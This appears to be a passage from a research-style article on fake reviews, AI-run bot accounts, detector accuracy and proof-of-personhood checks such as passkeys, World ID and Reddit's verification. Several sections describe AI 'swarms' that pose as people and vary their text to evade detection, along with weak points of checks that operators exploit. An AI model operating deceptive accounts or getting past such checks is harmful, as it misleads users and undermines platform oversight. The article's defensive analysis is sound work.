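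A removal count goes up when people submit more fakes, when the site gets better at finding them, or when it wrongly removes more genuine reviews, so the 73% rise doesn't mean that people posted 73% more fakes. TechInformed's *Trustpilot tackles review bombing with AI* reports that automatic removals had already risen by 53% in 2024, which Trustpilot attributed to better detection. Trustpilot also blames growing use of AI by "bad actors". Both explanations may be true, but the count alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

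It also doesn't show how many fakes remain. If Trustpilot caught 90% of the fakes, fewer than 900,000 got through in 2025. If it caught half, another 7.8 million are online, and about one in eight reviews it published that year is fake.

Figures from other sites measure different things:

| Site | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Trustpilot, 2025 | 11% | Submitted reviews that the company removed as fake |
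| Yelp and TripAdvisor, typical year | up to 9% | Submitted reviews that they removed as fraudulent or not credible |
| Yelp restaurants, older data | about 16% | Reviews that Yelp's algorithm filtered out |
| Google Maps, 2026 | 1.95% | New reviews that disappeared within seven days |

The second row comes from Watson (2026), a paper on how sites warn their users about cheating. The last row comes from an outside count described in *Google Maps businesses lose 1.95% of new reviews in 7 days* (Rijo, 2026). It can't be compared with Trustpilot's 11%, because outsiders never see the reviews that Google blocks before publication, and writers delete some of the reviews that disappear. The count, which covered 2.7 million reviews, can still help test whether a rule has an effect. Google had introduced a rule in April against reviews that name staff, but these disappeared at 1.01 times the rate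 of others, so the rule seems to have made almost no difference within the first week.

A 2023 UK government study estimated that at least 10% of reviews on e-commerce platforms that host other sellers were fake, while industry estimates that Watson cites put the share at around 30%. Shoppers can't use these estimates or the removal figures to work out what share of the reviews on a particular page is fake.

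Buying some fakes and seeing which survive is a more direct test. In *Facebook, Google and Trustpilot fail to filter out fake reviews*, the consumer organisation Which? describes setting up a fake business on Google and buying reviews for it. The reviews appeared, although Google had said that automated systems scan every review before publication. The broker told Which? that Trustpilot doesn't like businesses buying reviews but that "millions of businesses still do", though a broker has a reason to make this sound normal. A small purchase proves that the filters can fail, but an auditor would need many purchases from different brokers to estimate how often they do.

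Shopping sites also have mixed incentives. Fake reviews can damage trust in a site, but products with higher average ratings sell better, and the site may take a share of each sale. Osborne reports that Canada's Competition Bureau is examining whether Amazon has a "business interest" in not removing fake reviews. The investigation is still open, and the Bureau has made no finding against Amazon.

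### What a business loses when it is caught

Language models made deleted accounts easy to replace, but a restaurant's name is harder to change, so some sites publicly warn customers about businesses that buy reviews. Yelp posts a Consumer Alert on the page of a business it catches, a practice that Advertising Law Updates' *Yelp Names And Shames Business Buying Reviews* calls a "name & shame campaign".

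Watson, Matherly and Kirmani found in *How Fake Review Alerts Help the Platform* (2026) that consumers penalise businesses that receive fake review alerts and think better of the site that posts them. This may weaken the common worry that a site looks bad when it admits to having fake reviews.

George Mason University (2026) announced in August that accounting professor Yi Cao had calculated how much a business is hurt by getting caught manipulating its reputation on a site like Yelp, and that the result "isn't pretty" for the cheats. Scripps News' *Why fake positive reviews may hurt businesses more than help* (2026), probably describing the same research, reported that fake praise can make a business lose its reputation and its customers' trust.

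The harm in Cao's question comes from getting caught, so it doesn't follow that fake praise harms a business whose customers never find out. Luca and Zervas found that restaurants cheat more when their reputation is weak, which makes even the harm from exposure hard to estimate. A restaurant that was already losing customers might have kept losing them without an alert, so comparing its sales before and after the alert could overstate the damage. The fairest comparison would be with similar businesses that also received suspicious reviews but no alert.

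In a YouGov survey for Yelp of more than 2,350 people who use reviews, 83% said they would avoid a business if they learned it had fake or paid-for reviews, according to BestLyfe Group's *Nearly 9 in 10 Consumers Oppose AI-Generated Reviews, New Research Shows* (2026). Stated intentions are a poor guide to behavior, so the evidence from actual alerts is more useful.

Suppose exposure would cost the restaurant in the example $50,000 in profit. The fake reviews bring in $7,500 to $13,500, so the owner loses money on average only if the chance of exposure is above 15% at the low end of that range or 27% at the high end. Trustpilot had 10,338 active warnings on business profiles in 2025, about one for every 750 fake reviews it removed. Many of those reviews may have belonged to the same few businesses, but quiet removals are clearly much more common than public warnings. A site that removes fake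 reviews without telling customers gives up much of the deterrent.

Public alerts create a risk, because a competitor could buy obviously fake reviews for an honest restaurant to get it punished. The wording of one Yelp alert, "someone may be trying to artificially inflate the rating", allows for this because it doesn't name the owner.

### The law in the United States, Britain and the EU

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, adopted a rule on reviews and testimonials in 2024. Britain brought in new provisions in 2025 under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The EU had already amended its directive on unfair commercial practices, with effect from May 2022.

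| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | October 2024 | April 2025 | May 2022 |
| Main bans on reviews | Reviews by people who don't exist or never used the product; payment for a positive or negative opinion; hidden reviews by insiders | Fake reviews; reviews that conceal a payment or other incentive | False reviews; saying that reviews come from real customers without reasonable checks |
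| Fake followers and likes | Buying or selling them to exaggerate commercial influence | No specific ban, though general rules on misleading practices may apply | False endorsements on social media, including likes |
| Who is liable | Businesses that write, sell, buy or use the fakes | The same, and sites that don't take reasonable steps against fakes | Businesses that post or commission fakes, and sites that make unchecked claims |
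| Maximum penalty | $53,088 per violation (2025 figure) | 10% of worldwide turnover, or £300,000 if that is higher | Set nationally, but at least 4% of turnover in the countries affected for joint cross-border cases |

None of these laws requires detecting AI text. The American rule, for example, depends on whether the reviewer exists and had the experience described, so a customer who uses a chatbot to describe a real meal honestly doesn't break it. Under that rule, a business that buys reviews or followers is liable if it knew or should have known that they were fake. If a court treated each of the restaurant's 20 reviews as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would exceed $1 million. That would deter the owner only if the owner expected the FTC to pursue a single restaurant.

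The biggest difference is that British law requires businesses that publish reviews to take reasonable and proportionate measures to prevent and remove fakes, while the FTC's rule doesn't make a site liable merely for hosting other people's reviews. The British requirement covers any company that publishes customer feedback, not only specialist review sites, according to Business Quarter. A site's records of what it found and how quickly it acted could therefore become evidence for or against it.

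The FTC brought cases over fake reviews before the rule existed. Advertising Law Updates mentions one against LendEDU, which presented its pay-to-play review sites for financial products as unbiased. Under the new rule, the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies in December 2025. A letter imposes no fine, but a company that receives one can't easily claim later that it didn't know the rules.

In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can now decide that a company has broken the law and fine it without going to court. Osborne reports that the CMA has launched several investigations into some of the largest companies. Google promised the CMA in January 2025 that it would act more strongly against fake reviews, and Amazon did the same in June 2025, but both promises came from investigations under the older law, so they don't show how the new powers work.

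In March 2026 Italy fined the review site Trustpilot €4 million, the clearest recent penalty in the EU. The Italian Competition Authority's *Trustpilot to pay a €4 million fine for unfair commercial practice* (2026) says the company did not adequately check whether reviews, including some it labelled as verified, were authentic. Trustpilot told Reuters it strongly disagreed and would appeal.

The authority's other main objection was that businesses could choose which customers to invite to write a review. If the restaurant in the example invited only 20 delighted customers and each gave five stars, its average would rise to 4.07, as it did with the fakes. Every review would be genuine, so removing fakes could not correct the score. A site can avoid this distortion by inviting all customers or a random sample.

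It is hard to measure whether the new laws have reduced fake reviews, because nobody can count the fakes that go undetected. An older American law was easier to evaluate because its effect was visible in published reviews. The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 stopped businesses from using contracts to silence critical customers, and INFORMS's *When Businesses Can’t Silence Reviews, Consumers Tell the Truth, New Study Finds* (2026) reports that reviews afterwards became more negative, detailed and informative. To evaluate a ban on fakes, researchers could repeat the Which? purchases every year and record what brokers charge and how many of the reviews stay online.

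## Detecting AI accounts and estimating how many are missed

A site can estimate how many AI accounts it has missed if it knows how often its detector is wrong. Detectors examine an account's text, behaviour and coordination with other accounts. Each approach has done well in some recent tests and badly in others, and much of the difference comes from which accounts the researchers chose.

### Text

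Many AI-text detectors measure how predictable a passage is to a language model, because AI text tends to contain fewer surprising words than human text. Short social-media posts contain little text to measure, and Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, judged ready-made detectors insufficient for them. Human readers in the same study classified 61% of tweets correctly when the AI tweets came from an ordinary model and 54% in a harder test, close to the near-chance results for product reviews.

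Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*. They took 73,521 real messages in 17 languages from Reddit and Telegram and had language models write counterparts to them. They also tried the detectors on posts from the fox8 botnet of 2023. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random AI text higher than a random human one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

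| Detectors | New messages | Single fox8 posts | Whole fox8 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five that had not learned from the new messages | 0.60–0.70 | 0.54–0.62 | 0.67–0.86 |
| The best three that had | 0.96–0.97 | 0.71–0.72 | 0.94–0.99 |

Even the best detectors did much worse on posts unlike their training data. Averaging each detector's scores over all of an account's posts restored its performance, and one detector reached an AUC of about 0.97 with just 20 posts per account.

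Averaging scores across an account's posts has a limit. If a detector's errors on different posts were independent and its scores followed a bell curve, averaging 20 posts would raise an AUC of 0.72 to more than 0.99. The actual figure is lower, which suggests that errors repeat within an account. Someone whose natural style resembles a model's may score high on post after post, so averaging more of their posts won't correct the mistake.

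The fox8 accounts were also easy to detect, because they had revealed themselves and used older models. Trokhymovych and colleagues expect detectors to do worse on today's bots. Text evidence is therefore most useful against accounts that post a lot of unedited model output, and of little use for an account with three short comments.

### Behaviour and history

Accounts also leave records that don't depend on the wording of their posts, such as when they were created, when they post, who follows them and which devices they use. Reddit may have used such records to catch 21 of the 34 accounts in the Zurich experiment.

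The timing of an account's actions can reveal automation. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) describes a detector that turns these actions into a sequence and measures how much the sequence compresses, as repetitive data does in a zip file. AI-driven accounts often act in more regular patterns than people do, so their sequences compress more.

An account's history can be more informative than its text. *Account-history features for social bot detection* (Katyal, 2026) used 2,432 Twitter accounts that reviewers had labelled by hand. A detector based on features such as account age, follower counts and profile completeness reached an AUC of 0.977, compared with 0.830 for one based on text and 0.981 for one that used both. When Katyal made the bots' text look more human, only the text detector got worse.

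This test was probably too easy, because it is easier to tell a bot from a celebrity than from an ordinary newcomer. In Katyal's data, 46% of the people had a verified badge, which Twitter then gave mainly to well-known accounts. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (Elmas, 2026) found the badge on only 0.35% of accounts in a broad sample of Twitter activity. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) argues that results on standard tests are often inflated in this way, and that researchers should test detectors on genuine users who post as often as bots. An account's history is also a poor guide when someone has stolen or bought an old account.

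A live experiment gave much worse results. La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026), in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, analysed five days of activity on a purpose-built social network with 225 human participants and 80 bots that adapted their behaviour. Ready-made detectors correctly classified 39% to 56% of accounts. About half of the accounts in this comparison were bots, so random guessing would have done roughly as well.

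Retraining the detectors on accounts from the same network improved them considerably, so a site that buys a detector should test it on its own accounts before relying on it. This is especially important if the site is new, as Digg was when its outside tools failed.

### Coordination between accounts

A detector can find some campaigns only by comparing accounts with one another. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested this on 195 real Telegram channels that covered the conflicts in Gaza and Iran in 2025. They added channels running fictional, AI-written campaigns to a copy of the data, so they knew which channels were fake and no Telegram user saw the false claims.

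Their best detector counted how often two channels published posts with nearly the same meaning within a few hours of each other. It then adjusted for how much each channel posts, because large news channels covering the same events inevitably publish many similar items.

When each fake channel pushed the campaign's message four times a day, the detector separated fake from genuine channels almost perfectly, even when half of the fakes wrote in Russian and half in English. For two quieter campaigns, the AUC was 0.94 and 0.87, but at most one of the ten most suspicious channels was fake. An AUC of 0.94 means that, on average, 6% of genuine channels look more suspicious than a fake one. Here that is about 12 of the 195 genuine channels, which is enough to fill the top ten.

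### The case for looking for unlikely agreement

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, 2026) that defenders should concentrate on coordination among accounts. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's responses, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

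Each account in a swarm may pass for a person, so checking accounts one at a time could fail. But accounts with a shared goal should agree more often than independent people. The Max Planck Society's summary, *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy*, calls this "statistically unlikely consensus". Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to scan for it continuously, with public audits. One advantage is that nobody has to judge whether the accounts' claims are true.

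How unlikely an overlap between two accounts is depends on how we assume they choose where to comment. Suppose a site has 1,000 active threads in a week, and two accounts each comment in 20 of them. If both chose threads at random, they would share 0.4 threads on average, and the chance of sharing eight or more would be below one in 100 million. But if both belong to knitters who comment only in the site's 40 knitting threads, they would share ten on average, so sharing eight would not be unusual. People don't choose threads at random, so ruling out random choice doesn't show that two accounts are connected.

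Fan groups and political campaigns are harder cases because their members do coordinate. A fan club may ask its members to vote for a song at noon, and a charity may give its supporters a text to post. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) treats coordination and inauthenticity as separate properties, and notes that researchers have had only limited success in telling authentic from inauthentic coordination. People can also do the same thing at the same time without an organiser. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) gives viral trends, memes and hashtags as examples.

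Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that a swarm is hard to distinguish from a sudden burst of genuine grassroots activity, and they expect attackers to imitate such bursts. In the Telegram test, catching 80% of the fake channels in one of the quiet campaigns meant wrongly flagging 16.6% of the genuine ones. The share wrongly flagged was 30% for "alternative geopolitics" channels and 27% for those aligned with Iran, but only 2% for Palestinian and Arab channels and zero for Israeli ones. Some of these groups were small, so the exact rates are uncertain. Antonakaki and Ioannidis explain that the detector mostly confused campaigns with channels that relay the same sources.

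The *Science* paper also recommends testing detectors in simulated social networks. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis tried this, every detector failed because a language model had also written the ordinary channels' posts. By the detector's measure, these channels were about 40 times more alike than real ones. Such simulations can therefore mislead, and the result suggests that campaigns will become harder to find on real sites as more people write with AI.

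Unlikely agreement among accounts is a good reason to investigate them but not enough to remove them. A moderator also needs evidence that the accounts don't belong to separate people, such as a shared device or a history with no activity outside the campaign. Relaxing that standard to catch AI swarms would be risky, because if swarms are rare, most groups flagged as swarms will be real people. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) saw no clear evidence as of October that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. They expect operations that combine people and AI to come first.

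### How many flags are correct

When a detector looks for something rare, most of its flags can be wrong even if its error rates are low. Suppose a site has 100,000 accounts and AI runs 5% of them. A detector catches 90% of the AI accounts and wrongly flags 2% of the human ones (its false positive rate). It flags 4,500 of the 5,000 AI accounts and 1,900 of the 95,000 human accounts, so about 70% of its flags are correct. If AI runs only 1% of the accounts, the same detector produces 900 correct flags and 1,980 wrong ones, so only about 31% are correct.

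These error rates are slightly better than those of Katyal's combined detector, which caught 89.6% of bots. Its other published results imply that it wrongly flagged about 4.5% of people.

| Detector | Share of accounts run by AI | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 5% | 4,500 | 1,900 | 70% |
| Example | 1% | 900 | 1,980 | 31% |
| Katyal's rates | 5% | 4,480 | 4,275 | 51% |
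| Katyal's rates | 1% | 896 | 4,455 | 17% |

In Katyal's own test, 94% of the flags were correct, but 43% of the test accounts were bots. So a buyer should ask what share of the test accounts were bots before trusting a figure like 94%. On a site where AI runs 1% of accounts, a detector that catches 90% of them must wrongly flag no more than about one person in 1,000 for nine in ten of its flags to be correct.

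A second check helps if it makes different mistakes. At 1% prevalence, a further test with the same error rates would reduce the 2,880 flagged accounts to 810 AI accounts and 40 people, if its errors were independent of the first test's. Two text detectors would probably misjudge the same people, so it is better to combine a text detector with behavioural evidence or user reports. La Gatta and colleagues found that human reports and software agreed on accounts little more often than chance, and that combining them worked better than either alone.

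### Estimating how many accounts are missed

A site can estimate the true number of AI accounts without knowing which flags are correct. If a share p of accounts is AI-run, the detector in the example flags this share of all accounts:

flagged share = 0.90 × p + 0.02 × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives:

p = (flagged share − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02)

The detector flagged 6,400 of 100,000 accounts, or 6.4%. It catches 90% of AI accounts and wrongly flags 2% of human accounts, so if p is the share of accounts that are AI, 0.90p + 0.02(1 − p) = 0.064, which gives p = 0.044 / 0.88 = 0.05. The site therefore has about 5,000 AI accounts, of which the detector missed about 500.

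This works only if the two error rates are right. The table shows what the same flagged share of 6.4% would imply under other assumptions:

| Assumed share of people wrongly flagged | AI share if the detector catches 90% | AI share if it catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.1% | 9.2% |
| 2% | 5.0% | 7.6% |
| 4% | 2.8% | 4.3% |
| 6% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

If the site guesses its error rates, it could estimate the AI share at anywhere from 0.5% to 9.2%. An assumed false positive rate above 6.4% would make the estimated number of AI accounts negative. The false positive rate matters most when AI accounts are rare, because nearly all the flagged accounts then belong to people.

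*Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) used a detector called OSM-Det to measure the share of AI-written posts on three platforms, and found a sharp rise from December 2022. Trokhymovych and colleagues later measured an AUC of only 0.60 to 0.62 for this detector on text it wasn't trained on. The rise is still informative, because it began just after ChatGPT's release and a constant error rate can't explain it, but the estimated share in any one month is much less reliable.

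A site can get a better estimate by measuring error rates on its own data. Comments from before 2022 are almost all human, so the share of them that a text detector flags approximates its false positive rate, as long as people's writing hasn't changed much since. The sample has to be large. If a detector flags 10 of 500 known humans, the best estimate of its false positive rate is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.0% to 3.6%. In the example, that range puts the AI share between 3.2% and 6.1%, even if the 90% catch rate is exactly right.

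The catch rate is harder to measure because it requires known AI accounts. *Karma Chameleons* (Floam, 2025) notes that there are few public lists of confirmed Reddit bots, apart from the company's own list of suspected Russian accounts. *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (Sun, Gaskin and colleagues, 2026) assembled 3,389 bots that users had identified, but these were mostly helpful and long-lived, and the team says it probably undercounted covert ones. Testing the detector on bots the site has already caught would overestimate the catch rate. Adding invented accounts to a copy of the site's data, as in the Telegram test, avoids this bias but only measures how well the detector finds accounts like the invented ones.

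Another approach is to adjust the detector's scores so that, for example, 70% of accounts with a score of 0.7 are bots. The sum of the scores then estimates the number of bots. *Improving Fake Profile Detection Through Multimodal Learning and Research-Guided Feature Integration* (2026) cites BotPercent, a 2023 method that combines several adjusted detectors to estimate the share of bots in a community. The adjustment can fail in a community unlike the one the data came from.

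Comparing two separate ways of finding AI accounts can also show roughly how many both missed. Suppose reviewers confirm 400 AI accounts that software found and 200 that users reported, with 100 on both lists. The software found half of the accounts that users reported. If it also found half of all AI accounts, there are 800 in total. The two lists contain 500 different accounts, so both methods missed 300. The number missed is probably higher, since users may also be more likely to miss an account that the software misses.

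### What a wrong flag costs

People wrongly flagged as AI can lose their accounts. Dawkins and colleagues warn that detectors may more often flag people with different language skills, and point out that AI can help people write clearly in a language they don't know well. Detectors may therefore flag non-native writers whether or not they use a chatbot.

As with honest reviews, a text detector may flag people who have a chatbot edit their own words. Suppose one in ten of the 95,000 people in the example does this, and the detector flags half of them. That is 4,750 people, more than the 4,500 AI accounts it catches. The text tests above don't measure this error, because they compared AI text with text people had written themselves. A site removing fake accounts should not treat AI editing as proof that an account is fake.

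Public suspicion often falls on established users too. Elmas studied more than a million checks that the public ran between 2020 and 2023 with Botometer, a tool that estimates how likely a Twitter account is to be a bot. The typical account checked was almost four years old, about twice the age of the typical account in the comparison sample. Elmas also cites research that found people increasingly accuse others of being bots to discredit them in political arguments.

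Botometer let users say whether an account was a bot, and 3,528 of 5,710 responses said the account was human. That share can't be used as an error rate, because people chose whether to respond and some were probably defending their own accounts. Elmas found that people who called an account human mostly made first-person claims about identity, while those who called it a bot cited evidence such as how often it posted. Appeals are difficult because an honest user's most natural defence is to say "I am a real person", and an AI account can write the same thing.

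Appeals also take time. At ten minutes each, reviewing the 6,400 flagged accounts in the example would take 1,067 hours, and operators can use a language model to write their appeals. A site that explains each flag in detail helps honest people respond but also shows operators how it caught them. Shadowbanned people may not know there is anything to appeal, so the share of flags a site overturns on appeal probably underestimates how many of its flags are wrong. Trokhymovych and colleagues say that nobody should use their detectors for automatic bans and that a person should review any penalty.

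### What moderators can and can't see

On Reddit, volunteers do much of this review. *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2023), a study of how Reddit moderators deal with AI-generated content, describes them as already strained before they had to enforce rules on AI. It cites research showing that people rely on misleading cues to recognise AI text, and that race and gender stereotypes influence whom they suspect of using it. Researchers also question how well commercial detectors work, so moderators can't simply use software to settle doubtful cases.

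The r/biohackers moderators shared the concern in the study's title. Moderators' reports are useful for learning which cues they rely on, but moderators can describe only the AI accounts they noticed.

Practice may not help moderators much if nobody tells them whether they were right. The participants in La Gatta and colleagues' experiment got no feedback on their reports and showed no improvement over five days. Reddit's moderators often get no feedback either.

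User reports can help moderators decide where to look. In the same experiment, 47% of accounts that participants reported once were bots, compared with 86% of those with four reports, although only seven accounts had that many. Participants never reported 38 of the 80 bots, so a lack of reports is weak evidence that an account is genuine.

Giving more weight to people with a good record of spotting bots raised the share of flagged accounts that were bots from 58% to 67%. But the researchers calculated those records from the same experiment, using the correct answers. A real site would have to build them by checking past reports, and would probably gain less.

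## Checking that a person is behind an account

A site that suspects an account can ask its operator to show that a person is behind it. For years the usual test was a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that people could solve and programs couldn't. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) cites a program that now passes every challenge in one widely used version, with no more attempts than a person needs. In 2010, operators could already pay people to solve the puzzles for as little as a dollar per thousand.

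A reputation system needs proof of personhood, which is evidence that a real and distinct person is behind an account, ideally without revealing who. The hard part is showing that the person is distinct. If one person runs 50 accounts, a check that only looks for a real person will pass all 50.

### What each check shows

A phone check shows only that someone can read messages sent to a number, not whether that person has other accounts. A working number often costs only cents. The number can also help companies track the user across sites.

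A passkey is a pair of cryptographic keys that replaces a password. The user's phone or password manager creates the pair, keeps the private key and gives the site the public one. To check the user, the site sends a random number. The phone asks for a fingerprint, a face or a PIN, then signs the number with the private key, and the site verifies the signature with the public key. The fingerprint never leaves the phone. The signature shows only that a device with the right key approved the request and reported that someone had unlocked it. The phone makes a new pair for each account, so one person can pass the check for 50 accounts by unlocking the same phone 50 times. The check also doesn't show who wrote the account's posts. If the site accepts passkeys from any software, an operator can even write a program that falsely reports that someone unlocked the device.

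For a document check, the user usually sends a photo of a passport or driving licence and a selfie to an outside company. The company judges whether the document is genuine and the faces match, then tells the site whether the user passed and sometimes the user's age. It can spot someone using one document for several accounts only if it keeps a record of earlier checks. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) warns that AI tools can fake the selfie, and that criminals can buy photos of people holding up their passports.

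To enroll someone in World ID, its operator photographs their eyes with a device called the Orb, turns the iris pattern into a code and checks that nobody enrolled earlier has the same one. The person's phone then holds a credential. When a site requests verification, the phone proves that its owner has enrolled and sends a number that is always the same for that person on that site but different on every other site. If the number turns up twice, the site can tell that one person is seeking two accounts, without learning their name. It can't tell whether the person using the phone is the one who enrolled. World ID also offers ways to verify without the Orb, so a site has to specify which methods it accepts.

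Porcelli cites World's own count of about 18 million verified people. Reddit had 121.4 million daily users at the end of 2025, according to PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026). Even if everyone with a World ID used Reddit every day, they would make up only about 15% of those users.

For the site, a personhood credential works like World ID, but a government or any other trusted body could issue it, with or without biometrics.

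| Check | What the site learns | Who else learns something | What an operator needs for 50 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | Someone can read texts sent to the number | The phone company | 50 numbers, or fewer if accounts may share one |
| Passkey | A device approved the request | Usually nobody | One phone and 50 touches |
| Government document | A document and a face passed | The verification company | One document, or 50 if the company rejects repeats |
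| World ID with the Orb | An enrolled person has no account here yet | World, at enrolment | 50 enrolled people |
| Personhood credential | A credential holder has no account here yet | The issuer, at enrolment | 50 credential holders |

### One account per person, without a name

Cryptographers proposed anonymous credentials in the 1980s. Adler and colleagues, a group of 32 from OpenAI, Microsoft, several universities and other organisations, applied the idea to AI accounts and set two requirements. An issuer gives each person at most one credential, and nobody can link what that person does on different sites, even if the sites and the issuer pool their records. They leave the technical method open, but a common one works like this:

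1. The person enrols with an issuer, for instance by showing a tax number. The issuer checks that it hasn't given this person a credential before.
2. The person's phone creates a secret number. The issuer certifies it without seeing it.
3. When the person joins a site, the phone computes a pseudonym = H(secret, site name). H is a one-way function, meaning that nobody can feasibly work back from the pseudonym to the secret.
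4. The phone sends the pseudonym with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The statement here is that the pseudonym comes from a secret the issuer has certified.
5. The site checks whether the pseudonym already has an account.

The same secret and site name always produce the same pseudonym, so a second registration fails, as does an attempt to return after a ban. A shop and a discussion site receive unrelated pseudonyms for the same person and can't match them. Friedman and Resnick had suggested pseudonyms that are free but can't be replaced, so that honest newcomers would no longer be treated with suspicion because of cheats who keep changing names.

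The limit applies per issuer. If a site accepts five issuers, a person who enrols with all of them can open five accounts, and ten such people can open 50.

Two years later, Porcelli still classes personhood credentials as a concept that has not been deployed and treats World ID as a separate biometric design. The nearest thing to a mass rollout is in the EU, where every member state must offer residents a free digital wallet holding identity data that is unique within that state. A European Commission paper says that proving possession of this data would be enough to indicate a human, provided a limit prevents reuse. But a wallet that shows its data plainly can leave traces that sites could match. From 24 December 2026, any site that requests data directly from a wallet must register.

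Porcelli proposes a way around both problems. One registered issuer would check the user's wallet and sign a limited number of tokens without seeing them, and the user's browser would spend one at each site. This suits a news site that wants to keep out undeclared crawlers better than it suits a site with karma, because a token carries no lasting pseudonym. If a person gets one token per site each week and the site asks for one only at registration, that person can open 52 accounts a year. To limit each person to one active account, the site would have to ask every account for a new token each week. The limit also works only if wallets restrict each person to one pseudonym at the issuer, which they don't yet do.

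### Reddit's labels and checks

Reddit chose a much lighter approach. On 25 March 2026, Huffman announced in "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)" that Reddit would keep removing harmful bots, label permitted ones, add checks for suspicious accounts and make reporting easier.

The labels began appearing on profiles on 31 March, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). Reddit marks software built on its own developer platform as "Developer Platform App" and other permitted automated accounts as "App". It notified accounts it had identified as automated and asked developers to register the rest. A volunteer moderator who runs a script for routine tasks could get a label even if they write every comment by hand, so Reddit encourages people to keep a separate account for automation.

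Reddit checks accounts that show signs of automation, such as posting unusually fast. It also planned to treat comments calling someone a bot as a signal. Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods* quotes Huffman as saying that checks would be rare and that this was "not sitewide human verification, let alone sitewide ID verification". The aim was to confirm "a person behind the account, not who that person is".

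At launch, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*, people could pass Reddit's check with a passkey or Face ID, and Reddit was considering World ID. Novaknown's November article lists World ID among the accepted methods but doesn't report when Reddit added it. Reddit asks for government documents only as a last resort where the law requires them, such as in Britain, Australia and, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026), some US states. Huffman promised that the checks would not reveal users' identities to Reddit or their usernames to outside companies.

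Huffman acknowledged the weakness of passkeys. Engadget's *Reddit is weighing identity verification methods to combat its bot problem* (2026) reports that he told a podcast shortly before the announcement that Face ID "proves there's a person there or gets you pretty far". The announcement more carefully described a passkey as evidence that "a human probably did something", but not as proof of individuality.

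Reddit may restrict an account that fails the check. Reddit does not try to establish whether AI wrote the posts, and leaves rules on that to each subreddit. Novaknown points out that the Zurich accounts would therefore have passed, since a researcher was behind each one. The new check could even have helped them, because in 2024 Reddit shadowbanned 21 of the 34 accounts within two weeks. If it had sent a verification prompt instead, one researcher with a phone could have cleared them all in a few minutes.

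In July Reddit said it now asks for verification from any account its systems detect as potentially automated (Hutchinson, 2026, *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views*). It doesn't seem to have published how many accounts it has checked or how many failed. The 20% fall in spam exposure isn't evidence that the checks work, because it covers January to March and Reddit announced the checks a week before the end of March.

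On 7 December Reddit also announced wider age checks (Sanders, 2026, *Reddit users fume at new age verification enforcement*). A model first estimates a user's age from information such as how long the account has existed, and then, if necessary, from its posts and subscriptions. If the result is inconclusive, the user verifies through Apple's or Google's app store, or sends a selfie or identity document to a company called Persona. An adult can pass an age check for many accounts unless somebody also counts them, so one user was too optimistic in calling mandatory age checks "one of the few sure ways to kill mass bot farms". A long account history also counts as a sign of adulthood, and Novaknown found Reddit accounts registered in 2022 on sale for about 56 cents.

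### Checking everyone or only suspects

The case for checking only suspected accounts is strongest when the detector makes many mistakes. In the earlier example, a site with 100,000 accounts flagged 4,500 AI accounts and 1,900 people. Checking only flagged accounts bothers those 1,900 people instead of all 95,000 on the site. Someone wrongly flagged also spends a few seconds with a phone instead of losing the account, at least if the check is light and works. PPC Land quotes a Reddit user whose Instagram account was wrongly flagged and who couldn't get it back even by sending videos of herself. Others feared that people would report accounts with unpopular views just to trigger checks on them, and Huffman's post gave no specific safeguards against this.

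Site-wide checks also drive people away. Several Reddit users said they would leave if the site required identity checks, and Ohanian wrote that he didn't know how to sell face-scanning "to redditors or even lurkers". In PPC Land's *Reddit at 21* (2026), Huffman argues that people are more honest and take part more when they can use a pseudonym.

Selective checks, however, miss any AI account that the detector misses, such as the 500 in the example. The better an account's writing, the more likely the detector is to miss it. Selective checks also can't enforce a limit of one account per person. If a suspect produces a valid credential, the site can't tell whether the same person runs ten other accounts that it has never checked. To ensure that each vote comes from a different person, a site has to check every voter.

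The type of check matters as much as who has to take it. If the check is a passkey and each account takes ten seconds, one worker could get all 4,500 flagged AI accounts through it in 12.5 hours, which costs about $63 at $5 an hour. Extending that check to everyone would inconvenience 95,000 people and hardly slow the operator down.

### Renting, delegating and losing a credential

People can rent out even a good credential. Users of Idena, a network that verified people by having them all take a test at the same time, rented their keys to what Porcelli calls puppeteers. Adler and colleagues accept that credentials will change hands and require them to expire or to re-authenticate their holders regularly. The renter then has to go back to the holder each time, which raises the price of renting but doesn't end the trade.

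A credential still makes banned accounts harder for the operator to replace, because a banned pseudonym stays banned. The operator in the earlier cost example needed 250 accounts to keep 50 when the site removed 80% of them. With phone numbers, the 200 extra accounts cost another $100 at that example's price of 50 cents each. With credentials, the operator has to find 250 willing people, and can't use a person on that site again once it bans their account. Cheap text had almost eliminated the loss from getting caught, and credentials make it substantial again.

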